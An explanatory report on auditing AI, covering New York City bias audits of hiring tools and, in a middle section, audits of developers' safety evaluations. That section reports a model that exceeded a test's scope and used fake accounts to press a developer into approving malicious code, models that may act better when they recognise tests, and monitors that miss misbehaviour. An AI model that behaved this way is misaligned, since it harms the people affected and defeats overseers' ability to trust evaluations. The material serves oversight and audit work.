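An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the resume example, 2% is about 51 people, so the auditor could have left out Native American men, Native American women, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. The auditor must justify the choice and still publish the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio with one division.

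A percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is too small to judge. In a pool of a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 19,000 (1.9%), though it is large enough for a very precise comparison. Tiny groups stay in when the pool is small. In DCWP's second worked example, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the 168 applicants with known sex and race. Three of the four scored above the median. Their rate of 75% ties with that of Hispanic men as the highest, so the other groups' rates are compared with it.

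A minimum number of people per group would address the problem better. HireVue's threshold of 50, for example, would exclude the four men in the small pool and keep the 19,000 in the large one.

### When the tool gives scores

Many tools score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample. A group's *scoring rate* is the share of its members who scored above that median, and its impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. In DCWP's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the scoring rate is 54.3% for men and 44.7% for women, so the ratio for women is 0.82.

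Few employers interview exactly the top half of their applicants. The table shows how the same tool could affect men and women at other cut-offs, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| What the employer does | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the bottom 10% | 91.9% | 87.7% | 0.95 |
| Advances everyone above the median | 54.3% | 44.7% | 0.82 |
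| Advances only the top 10% | 11.9% | 7.7% | 0.65 |

An employer that interviews only the top tenth could therefore report a ratio of 0.82 when its actual ratio is 0.65. Two groups with identical scoring rates could still reach the top tenth at very different rates if one group's scores are more spread out. Coarse scores are also a problem, because on a five-point scale with a median of 3, only people who score 4 or 5 count as above the median, and they may be a small minority.

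The median is practical because a vendor can use one calculation for 200 customers with different cut-offs. But an employer that knows its own cut-off should also ask for the ratio at that cut-off.

### What the calculation leaves out

A New York bias audit has no pass or fail result. DCWP confirms that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, though separate anti-discrimination laws still apply. A vendor that advertises that it "passed" the audit has probably applied its own threshold.

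The calculation also doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants by coin toss would be useless, but it would get ratios close to 1, given enough applicants. A tool with a low ratio might measure a skill the job needs. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would have to compare applicants' scores with their later performance at work.

The audit also leaves out age and disability, because the EEO-1 categories cover only sex, race and ethnicity. HRD reports that in the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, a Black job seeker claims that companies using Workday's software passed him over for more than 100 positions because of his race, age and disability. A New York bias audit would address race but not the other two.

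The audit also leaves out people who never applied. DCWP states that the audit requirement does not cover software used to search a resume bank or decide whom to invite to apply. The rule defines a candidate as someone who has submitted the information needed to apply, so it may exclude people who give up partway through an assessment.

The required audit also covers only the tool, though recruiters and later interviews affect who gets the job. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines about 497,000 candidate and vacancy records from five years at a public employment agency. Women and men fared about equally overall, but there were substantial disparities between stages of the process. Small gaps can also add up. If a group has an impact ratio of 0.85 at both the software stage and the interview, its overall ratio is 0.72 compared with a group that does best at both.

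### The case for a narrow measure

Despite these omissions, a narrow calculation has several advantages. It can be cheap once somebody has collected the records, and two auditors with the same table will get the same ratios. Outsiders can also check the work. Every *z* value given above for the resume example comes from counts that employers must publish.

A fixed format also helps an employer compare vendors, because tables of ratios are easier to compare than written discussions of fairness. The comparison is sound only if the audits cover similar jobs, use the same type of data, and report the same kind of rate, since selection rates and scoring rates aren't interchangeable.

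The lack of a passing score has one benefit. In Gujarat, auditors invented pollution readings just under the legal limit, and a legal minimum of 0.8 might tempt auditors of hiring tools to invent ratios just above it. But without a minimum, a bad result has no automatic consequence, and its effect depends on whether applicants, lawyers or regulators read it.

A law that required proof of validity would reveal more, but the auditor would need months of data on how new hires performed. Many small employers don't have enough hires for such a study, let alone the budget. New York's calculation makes more sense as a minimum, which is how DCWP describes it. Once the auditor has the records, adding significance tests, the ratio at the employer's real cut-off and a separate table for each type of job costs little. An employer that wants to know how its own applicants fared should write those additions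 into the contract.

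## Auditing a developer's safety evaluations

An auditor of a hiring tool can count the people the tool has accepted or rejected. When a developer claims its model is safe, the harm at issue may never have occurred, so the auditor has to judge the claim from tests, documents and the developer's reasoning.

### Why test results don't settle the matter

A test of a dangerous ability gives a *lower bound*, the least that the model can do. If testers get a model to carry out a cyberattack, it has that ability. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped too soon. Better instructions, extra software tools or further training might have changed the result, and a criminal could spend months on something the testers tried for a week.

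A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a trial in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed they were being tested.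 If they noticed, their good behavior is weak evidence of how they would act outside tests.

No single test is conclusive, so a developer has to combine test results, safeguards and its own judgment into an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen. If either of these claims is false, the conclusion may be wrong even if every test was accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

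### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a model could misbehave in each of 300 test runs but never does. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* clean runs, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million clean runs.

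A 1% limit on the failure rate isn't very reassuring for a popular model. If the model handled 10 million tasks a day, nearly 100,000 failures a day would still be consistent with the test result.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Thirty runs in each of ten scenarios make 300 runs, but if the scenario decides whether the model misbehaves, the testers have only ten independent observations. Ten clean observations only show that the rate is below 26%. Another assumption is that the graders notice every failure. If they catch half, the testers need twice as many runs to establish the same limit.

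It is more damaging if the model recognizes that it is being tested. If it recognizes 90% of the runs as tests and behaves well in all of those, only 30 runs show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. Nobody knows the actual percentage, so the testers can't correct for it simply by running more tests. The limit also doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the one request that works instead of choosing requests at random.

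Developers can reach lower failure rates by combining safeguards. If a model misbehaves in one run in 1,000 and a monitor misses one case of misbehavior in 1,000, multiplying the rates gives one run in a million with undetected misbehavior. Testers could check each rate with a few thousand trials. But the multiplication works only if the monitor catches the model's actual misbehavior as reliably as it caught the test cases. If the model misbehaves mainly in ways that the monitor can't detect, the combined rate could be close to one in 1,000. An auditor should therefore test the safeguards together as well as separately.

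### Counting failures in chosen scenarios

Testers can count some kinds of bad behavior directly. One model, tested on one challenge with its safeguards off, behaved badly in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%). Because the test was so specific, the result is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

Using more scenarios helps, but the result still depends on which ones the testers pick. Suppose a testing firm measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks, with the same number of runs in each of 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated in 0.8% of the runs in every scenario. The first model has one weakness that a developer could probably find and fix, while the second might cheat anywhere. A buyer should ask for the results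 by scenario and check whether any of the scenarios resemble its own work.

A low rate of cheating also doesn't show that a model is safe in other respects. An agent that rarely cheats might still help someone write malicious software.

### Three functions for outside assessors

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) divides the work of outside assessors into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

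*Confirmation* means checking the developer's own assessment. Assessors can rerun tests, usually those whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold. This can expose coding errors, biased scoring, or a model whose answers change greatly with small changes in wording. Rerunning a test requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact instructions and scoring rules. Results still vary somewhat, because the same model can answer the same question differently.

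Assessors can also review the design of a test without running it. They might find that a quiz about pathogens measures general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, or that a hacking exercise tests puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out real attacks. Such a review can't catch errors made while running the test. In a *holistic review*, assessors follow the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. They look for circular arguments, selective evidence, and claims that a danger is absent because nobody has found it. But the documents they read describe how safeguards should work, and the safeguards may work differently in practice.

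*Robustness* means testing the safety claim with methods that the assessor chooses. Assessors who attack a model's safeguards need them in place, unlike those who test what the model can do. A result is more credible if several teams reach it by different methods. The Forum warns that the quality of outsiders' methods varies, and that few people have both the testing skills and the specialist knowledge.

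*Supplementation* means helping the developer do its own assessment, for instance when biosecurity experts design a test that the developer's staff couldn't. Those experts shouldn't later verify the same test.

Confirmation is the closest of these functions to an audit, and robustness testing can supply some of the evidence for it. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that assessors would examine, recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. That makes sense for security, but it lets the developer decide what assessors need, and people find some problems only by looking at material that seemed irrelevant.

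### Working through the audit

The auditor first restates the developer's argument as a list of claims, with the evidence and assumptions behind each. This makes it easier to see whether the conclusion is stronger than its support. In its August report, Anthropic calls severe, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely". Four such claims can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent, but they support it much less if one blind spot affects them all.

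The auditor then picks the tests on which the conclusion depends most, since rerunning a test is of little use if the conclusion would hold without it. The auditor needs to rerun those that are sound and redesign any that measure the wrong thing.

For each important test, the auditor checks how hard the testers tried. The records should show how many attempts they made, which tools the model had, how much computing power they used, and whether anyone retrained the model to overcome its refusals. Scores at several levels of effort are more informative than one final score, because if the score was still rising when the testers stopped, the model's real ability is probably higher. An auditor can also test the testers by hiding an ability in a model and seeing whether they find it.

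Auditors need to check data and logs even when the developer is acting in good faith. Anthropic found its models' first three break-ins by searching roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, but the search left some records out. Staff came across these while gathering files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned 481 million records for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Claude may share blind spots with the models it reviews, so an auditor could check that result by having people read a random sample of the records, including some that the scan had not flagged.

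Small errors matter when there is little evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and concluded that the results provided little information about the overall level of risk.

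Safeguards need to be tested under working conditions. A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after disclosing a gap in a *classifier*, a program that screens for dangerous content. The company had missed the gap for eleven months, and a reviewer who read only the description of the classifier would probably have missed it too. Attacking a safeguard is a better way to find such gaps, as METR has done with the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

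The auditor should also find out who decided that the risk was acceptable, what they had read, whether anyone objected, and whether they set the threshold before or after seeing the results. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes but can't replace an independent review.

An audit report should also state what evidence would have changed the verdict. METR came close to doing this in its review of the February report. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. An auditor should say both whether it agrees with the developer's conclusion and whether the developer's evidence supports it, since a developer can be right about the risk without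 having shown it.

### METR's October 2026 review of misalignment risk

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk claims since 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft report with and without redactions, which let the reviewers see what would be withheld from the public.

The October 2026 review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. It had a narrower basis because the reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the August report, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

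The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

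Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments, though they made minor edits. When a developer can block publication, published reviews may be more favorable than unpublished ones.

METR's agreement rested on the model's limited abilities, so it no longer applies once models become more capable. A conclusion based on strong safeguards might last longer. METR's next assessment suggested that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

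### METR's November 2026 assessment of research acceleration

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build better models, their abilities could outgrow existing safeguards before the next audit.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw data on training methods, computing power, staffing, the use of AI, and the test scores of unreleased models. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

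METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 until then:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% range: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
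| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

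The figure for all developers is lower, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The results come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so they may not carry over to messier work.

Access to internal data affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Public models alone could have supported a different explanation, that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

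METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about how Anthropic had described the speed-up. Anthropic's public August report said it was less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

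The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold applies once the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said only that it was plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra notes that Anthropic itself stated in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

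Outsiders can check only part of this work. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. The list helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

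### Who initiated and paid for these reviews

Anthropic engaged METR and controlled what METR could see. In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment, and on October 15 it announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders examine the material and publish their reasoning. The update also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

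According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but did receive free use of AI models, mainly for analyzing data. The October review's opening scope statement does not mention payment. METR discloses that it relies on access and free model use from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering.

Working without a fee removes an evaluator's most obvious reason to please the developer. METR still needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work, and a harsh report could lead Anthropic to withdraw it. The November assessment contradicted Anthropic on an important point, which suggests that this pressure didn't decide the result. A legal right of access would protect less established evaluators better than their reputations can.

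Auditors need more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important as well. Other teams can't easily repeat an assessment that depends on eleven weeks inside a company.

### Checking claims or producing evidence

Some evaluators doubt that safety claims are ready to be audited. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra wants outsiders to form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competing developers could then copy measures that work, and outside scientists could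 judge whether an evaluator had been too friendly to the company.

The objection is strong for claims such as "the risk is low", which contain no number or agreed test. It is weaker for narrower claims, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described or counted its survey answers correctly. Those checks found errors at Anthropic. The two approaches also depend on each other, because a developer that knows outsiders will publish evidence has a reason to make its claims precise enough to hold up against it. Redactions are the main obstacle, as the November assessment shows, and Cotra accepts that perfect transparency isn't achievable.

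### How harm audits and safety audits differ

| | Harm audit | Safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Records of people whom the system has affected | Tests, logs, documents and interviews, and the argument that joins them |
| Criteria | A defined measure, such as an impact ratio | Whether the evidence supports the claim, often against a threshold that the developer wrote |
| Likely error | Missing records, or groups too small to compare | Testers who stopped too soon, a model that recognized the test, or a danger nobody considered |
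| Repeatability | Two auditors with the same records get the same ratios | Test results vary, and competent reviewers may weigh the same evidence differently |
| Shelf life | Until the tool, its settings or the applicants change; New York City allows a year | Until the model, its safeguards or the known methods of attack change, which may take only weeks |

Audit findings go out of date quickly, which is a reason to audit the company at regular intervals instead of reviewing each model on its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called regular assessment of a company much more promising for misalignment risks than reviews tied to releases.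 A model can do harm inside the company before its release, and a release review would come too late to prevent that. Assurance levels, which grade the access and work behind a conclusion, don't stop the conclusion from going out of date, since even a thorough audit describes the company at a particular time.

Some audits fall between the two types. A hiring tool with no customers yet has no real applicants, so its auditor must rely on test data and argue that the data resemble future use. An auditor investigating a break-in by an AI agent is studying a harm that did occur, but can learn little from one event about how often it would happen again. A medical chatbot may often give slightly wrong advice but give fatal advice too rarely for an auditor to measure how often it happens. The auditor could calculate a rate for the common errors, examine the safeguards against the fatal ones, and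 report a separate conclusion on each.

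## Relying on one audit across many deployers: rules and documents

A vendor that has paid for an audit wants all its customers to accept it, and most are happy to. An employer that relies on the audit treats it as enough to make its own decision or meet its own legal duty. Whether the employer should rely on it depends on whose records the auditor examined and what the auditor left for the employer to check.

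### What sharing saves and what it misses

A shared audit of the hiring tool replaces 200 separate ones. It can also give the auditor better access, since the vendor would probably refuse to open its code and logs to 200 auditors. Small employers that could never afford their own audit benefit too.

Pooling records also makes it easier to detect a real gap. Suppose the tool advances 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants everywhere. An employer with 250 white and 50 Black applicants would get a *z* of about 1.3, which could easily be due to chance. Pooling the records of 200 such employers would raise *z* to about 18. Pooling helps most with small groups. At the proportions in New York's official example, an employer with 500 applicants would have only about three Native American women.

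The drawback of relying on one audit is that nobody examines each deployer's own use of the tool. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the average looks fair. The pymetrics records show a similar pattern. The software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, but Bommasani and colleagues found that about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them.

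A vendor's customers may not be using the same model. pymetrics trained its models on each client's own employees, and only 42 of the 555 models in the records served more than one company. A pooled ratio for such a vendor averages across hundreds of models that a given employer never used.

Local decisions matter even when every deployer uses the same model. *Applied and Filtered* traces disparities at Barcelona's public employment agency partly to the keywords its analysts chose and the shortlists staff drew up by hand, neither of which a vendor's auditor would see.

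### New York's rule on sharing

Under section 5-302 of the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) rules, an employer may rely on a bias audit that uses other employers' records only if it gave the auditor records of its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool. The same conditions apply to employment agencies.

An employer may rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit.

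DCWP gives three examples:

| Who needs the audit | Records from several employers | Its own records alone | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer about to use the tool for the first time | Allowed, with nothing to contribute | It has none | Allowed |
| An employment agency with 6 months of use and too few records | Allowed if it gives the auditor its 6 months of records | Not enough | Allowed |
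| An employer with 3 years of use and enough records | Allowed if it gives the auditor its 3 years of records | Allowed | Not allowed |

The one-year deadline runs from the date of the audit. Before the agency began using the tool, it relied on an audit based on test data. That audit is now 10 months old, so the agency needs a new one within two months, even though it has used the tool for only six. An employer that adopts a tool when the vendor's audit is 11 months old will need another audit within a month, and by then it will have records to contribute.

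An existing customer must give its records to the auditor. If it doesn't provide them in time, it can't simply adopt the finished report. So a vendor that wants the audit to cover all its customers has to collect their records on a common schedule.

The rule allows test data only when historical data is insufficient, but in the examples the first-time employer and the agency may both use test data even if other employers have plenty of records. DCWP seems to consider only whether the employer or agency has enough records of its own. That lets a new customer choose an audit based on invented applicants over one based on real ones.

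It is also unclear how long a first-time user keeps its exemption. Under a literal reading, an employer that qualified because it had "never used" the tool would stop qualifying on the first day of use. DCWP probably doesn't intend this, since the agency in its example keeps relying on its first audit for the rest of the year, though that audit used test data. The rule also doesn't explain when an update turns a tool into a new one, so the pooled records may come from versions that the vendor no longer sells.

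### What a small contributor adds

The duty to contribute prevents an employer from relying on other companies' records while withholding its own. But a small employer's records barely affect the pooled result. Suppose 199 employers supply records of 49,750 men, 48% of whom advanced, and the same number of women, 46% of whom advanced. The impact ratio for women is 0.958. The 200th employer has 250 applicants of each sex and advanced 125 men but only 50 women, a ratio of 0.40. Adding its records lowers the pooled ratio to 0.955.

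All 200 employers can publish 0.955, including the one whose own ratio is 0.40. In DCWP's examples, the employer's records are for the auditor's "use and consideration", but the auditor has no duty to calculate that employer's ratio separately or to warn the employer if the ratio is bad. The public summary must give the source of the data but need not give separate results for each employer.

The rule also sets no minimum for how much data an employer must contribute. An employer that doesn't ask applicants about sex or race can add only to the number of people whose category is unknown. Employers have some control over whether applicants are asked. Bommasani and colleagues report that pymetrics let each client decide whether to allow the collection of demographic data.

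An employer with three years of records can choose between an audit of its own use and a pooled one. If its own results are poor, the pooled audit will usually look better. According to the law firm Littler, DCWP wants auditors to explain any limits on the periods or regions covered because it was concerned that companies might leave some out to improve their results. Pooling can also make an employer's results look better, even when no data is left out.

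The auditor already has every contributor's records, so at little extra cost it could send each employer a private table of its own counts and ratios, with a warning where the numbers are too small to interpret. An employer can ask for this in its contract.

### How accountants share one report

Accountants have long dealt with this problem in outsourced services such as payroll. A company's financial auditor needs to know whether the payroll provider's figures are reliable, but the provider can't host an auditor from every customer. Instead, it hires one auditor to examine its *controls* (the procedures that prevent or catch errors), and the customers' auditors use that auditor's report.

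In the United States, a report on controls that affect customers' financial reporting is called a *SOC 1* report, as the audit firm Linford & Co explains. Some AI developers already hold *SOC 2* reports, which have a similar structure but cover matters such as security. The international counterpart of SOC 1 is ISAE 3402, published in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3402* (2022). That standard applies only to services relevant to financial reporting, so an auditor of a hiring tool could copy its structure but couldn't claim to have followed it.

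These reports list *complementary user entity controls*, the tasks the provider assumes its customers will perform. A payroll provider might assume that each customer checks the hours it submits. The British IT company ANS (2025) states in its SOC 2 report that its controls met its commitments only if its customers' and subcontractors' controls worked too. An audit of a hiring tool could require employers to use the tool only for certain jobs and keep the minimum score within the range the auditor tested. If the auditor tested minimum scores of 60 to 75 and an employer sets the minimum at 90, the employer can no longer rely on the audit's conclusion.

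Under the *inclusive method*, the auditor examines subcontractors' relevant controls along with the provider's. The alternative is the *carve-out method*, in which the auditor leaves out those controls but examines how the provider monitors its subcontractors, for instance whether it reads their audit reports. If the hiring tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, the vendor's auditor will probably have to carve the model out, because the developer has no contract with that auditor. The auditor should then identify the model version in the report and say whether the vendor repeats its tests when the developer changes the model.

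The period a report covers also matters. A *type 1* report covers the description and design of the controls on one date. A *type 2* report also covers whether they worked over a period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. ANS's report covers 12 months, while the one from the travel company ATPI (2025) covers only three. PCAOB's *AS 2601*, the US standard for auditors who use such reports, warns that tests may give less support if they covered a short period or took place long ago. For a hiring tool, a type 1 report could show that the vendor has a sensible procedure for finding bias, but only a type 2 report could show that the vendor followed it.

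When the audited period ends before the customer's financial year does, the provider often sends a *bridge letter* stating that it knows of no material change in its controls since then. The provider writes this letter and no auditor tests it, so it is much weaker evidence than the report. A useful bridge letter from an AI vendor would list every change to the model, filters and default settings since the audit, and give the results of rerunning the auditor's main tests.

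Use of SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports is usually restricted. They are meant for customers and their auditors, who know how the customer uses the service and can consider the report together with the customer's own controls. New York City instead requires employers to publish a summary of a bias audit, which helps applicants and researchers. An AI audit could combine the two approaches, with a public summary of the main results and a fuller report for deployers that includes the settings and test details.

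### Someone has to read the report

In accounting, AS 2601 makes the customer's auditor responsible for deciding whether the shared report provides enough evidence. That auditor should ask about the reputation of the auditor who wrote the report and check whether the tests are relevant to this customer. If the report isn't sufficient, the customer's auditor can discuss the work with the other auditor, ask for more tests or do them itself. It may not cite the shared report as a partial basis for its own opinion, because the two auditors cannot divide responsibility for the audit.

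Even professional auditors sometimes skip this work. The Center for Audit Quality (2017), an industry body, lists failures that inspectors found in audits of American brokers and dealers. Some auditors obtained the shared report but never evaluated it, and others didn't test the controls that the report left to the customer.

New York's law has no equivalent of the customer's auditor. An employer can meet its duty to publish the results by linking to a summary on another website, such as the vendor's, without anyone at the company having read it. A small employer may not have anyone who could judge it. A trade association or a group of customers could hire one reviewer to read the vendor's report for them all, which would cost much less than another audit.

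The accounting standard AS 2601 requires the shared auditor to be independent of the provider but not of every customer, while New York bans ties to employers that use the tool. That ban makes it harder for a vendor with thousands of customers to find an auditor. The looser accounting rule would be reasonable when the auditor has small ties to one customer among hundreds, but not when it has ties to a large customer whose own results are part of the audit.

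Under AS 2601, if the shared auditor finds fraud, illegal acts or uncorrected errors that may affect customers, it must also find out whether the provider has told the affected customers, unless the matter is clearly trivial. If the provider refuses to tell them, the auditor informs the provider's audit committee, and should consider resigning if the committee doesn't respond appropriately. An auditor of a hiring tool needs at least this duty, and preferably a contractual right to tell the employers directly.

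### What a shareable report must contain

Before accepting work under ISAE 3402, an auditor must establish that the scope won't be too limited to be useful to customers. DCWP's rule doesn't require this. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* also draws on accounting for its report template, and adds recommendations for improving the system.

A report that many deployers can rely on needs a scope statement like that of any other audit. It should also contain:

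- **The versions and features covered.** This includes whether all customers use the same model, and which settings the auditor tested.
- **The source of the records.** The report should give the number of contributing employers, the types of job, the share of records from the largest contributor, and any records the auditor left out.
- **Results by type of job.** Each contributor should also receive its own results privately.
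- **The deployer's tasks.** These are the conditions that an employer must meet for the conclusion to apply to it.
- **Suppliers.** The auditor should name any outside model or data service, say whether it examined it, and describe how the vendor monitors it.
- **Tests and results.** PCAOB's *AI 18*, an auditing interpretation that has nothing to do with artificial intelligence, asks for the nature, timing and extent of the tests, in enough detail for another auditor to judge their effect. Failed tests belong here too.
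- **An end date and a list of changes that end reliance sooner.** The vendor should have to notify customers of any such change.
- **The intended users.** The report should say who may rely on it and for what purpose.

The last item affects who can sue the auditor. In many US states, a careless auditor is liable only to its client and to the people or limited groups it knew would rely on its work. Naming the deployers strengthens their claim, but the auditor may charge more for the added risk.

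An employer can use the list to decide what it still has to do. If the report covers the employer's version, type of job and cut-off, the employer may only need to check its own selection rates. If the report doesn't give the versions or the jobs, the employer can't tell whether the audit applies to it, even if the ratios look good.

### Relying on an audit does not excuse discrimination

An employer can comply fully with New York City's audit law and still break the law against discrimination. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checks whether the audit and notices exist, and refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

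Under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, applicants can challenge a particular hiring practice that disadvantages their group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the applicants can win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

A pooled bias audit gives the employer little help with any of this, because the relevant numbers are those for its own applicants. A New York audit also doesn't measure whether the tool predicts job performance or compare it with alternatives. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an employer couldn't excuse a discriminatory test by showing that its final promotions were balanced. A balanced average across 200 employers is even further from the practice the applicant is challenging.

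The employers' association DirectEmployers (2026) warned its members in June that the federal guidelines focused on specific jobs rather than blended averages, and that employers cannot pass accountability to the vendor. Applicants can still sue under the statute despite the recent vote to rescind those guidelines.

State laws differ in how much credit they give for testing. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally. Under Connecticut's SB 5, whose framework for hiring tools takes effect in October 2027, using such a tool is no defense to a discrimination claim, but courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. A shared audit could count as such evidence, and should carry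 more weight if the employer can show that it read the report, met the conditions and checked its own results.

An employer can also ask the vendor to cover its losses if applicants sue. The employer remains legally responsible, and the agreement is worth only as much as the vendor can pay. The Washington Legal Foundation also advises employers to negotiate for notice of changes and help with audits, which could prevent a claim.

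### Mobley v. Workday

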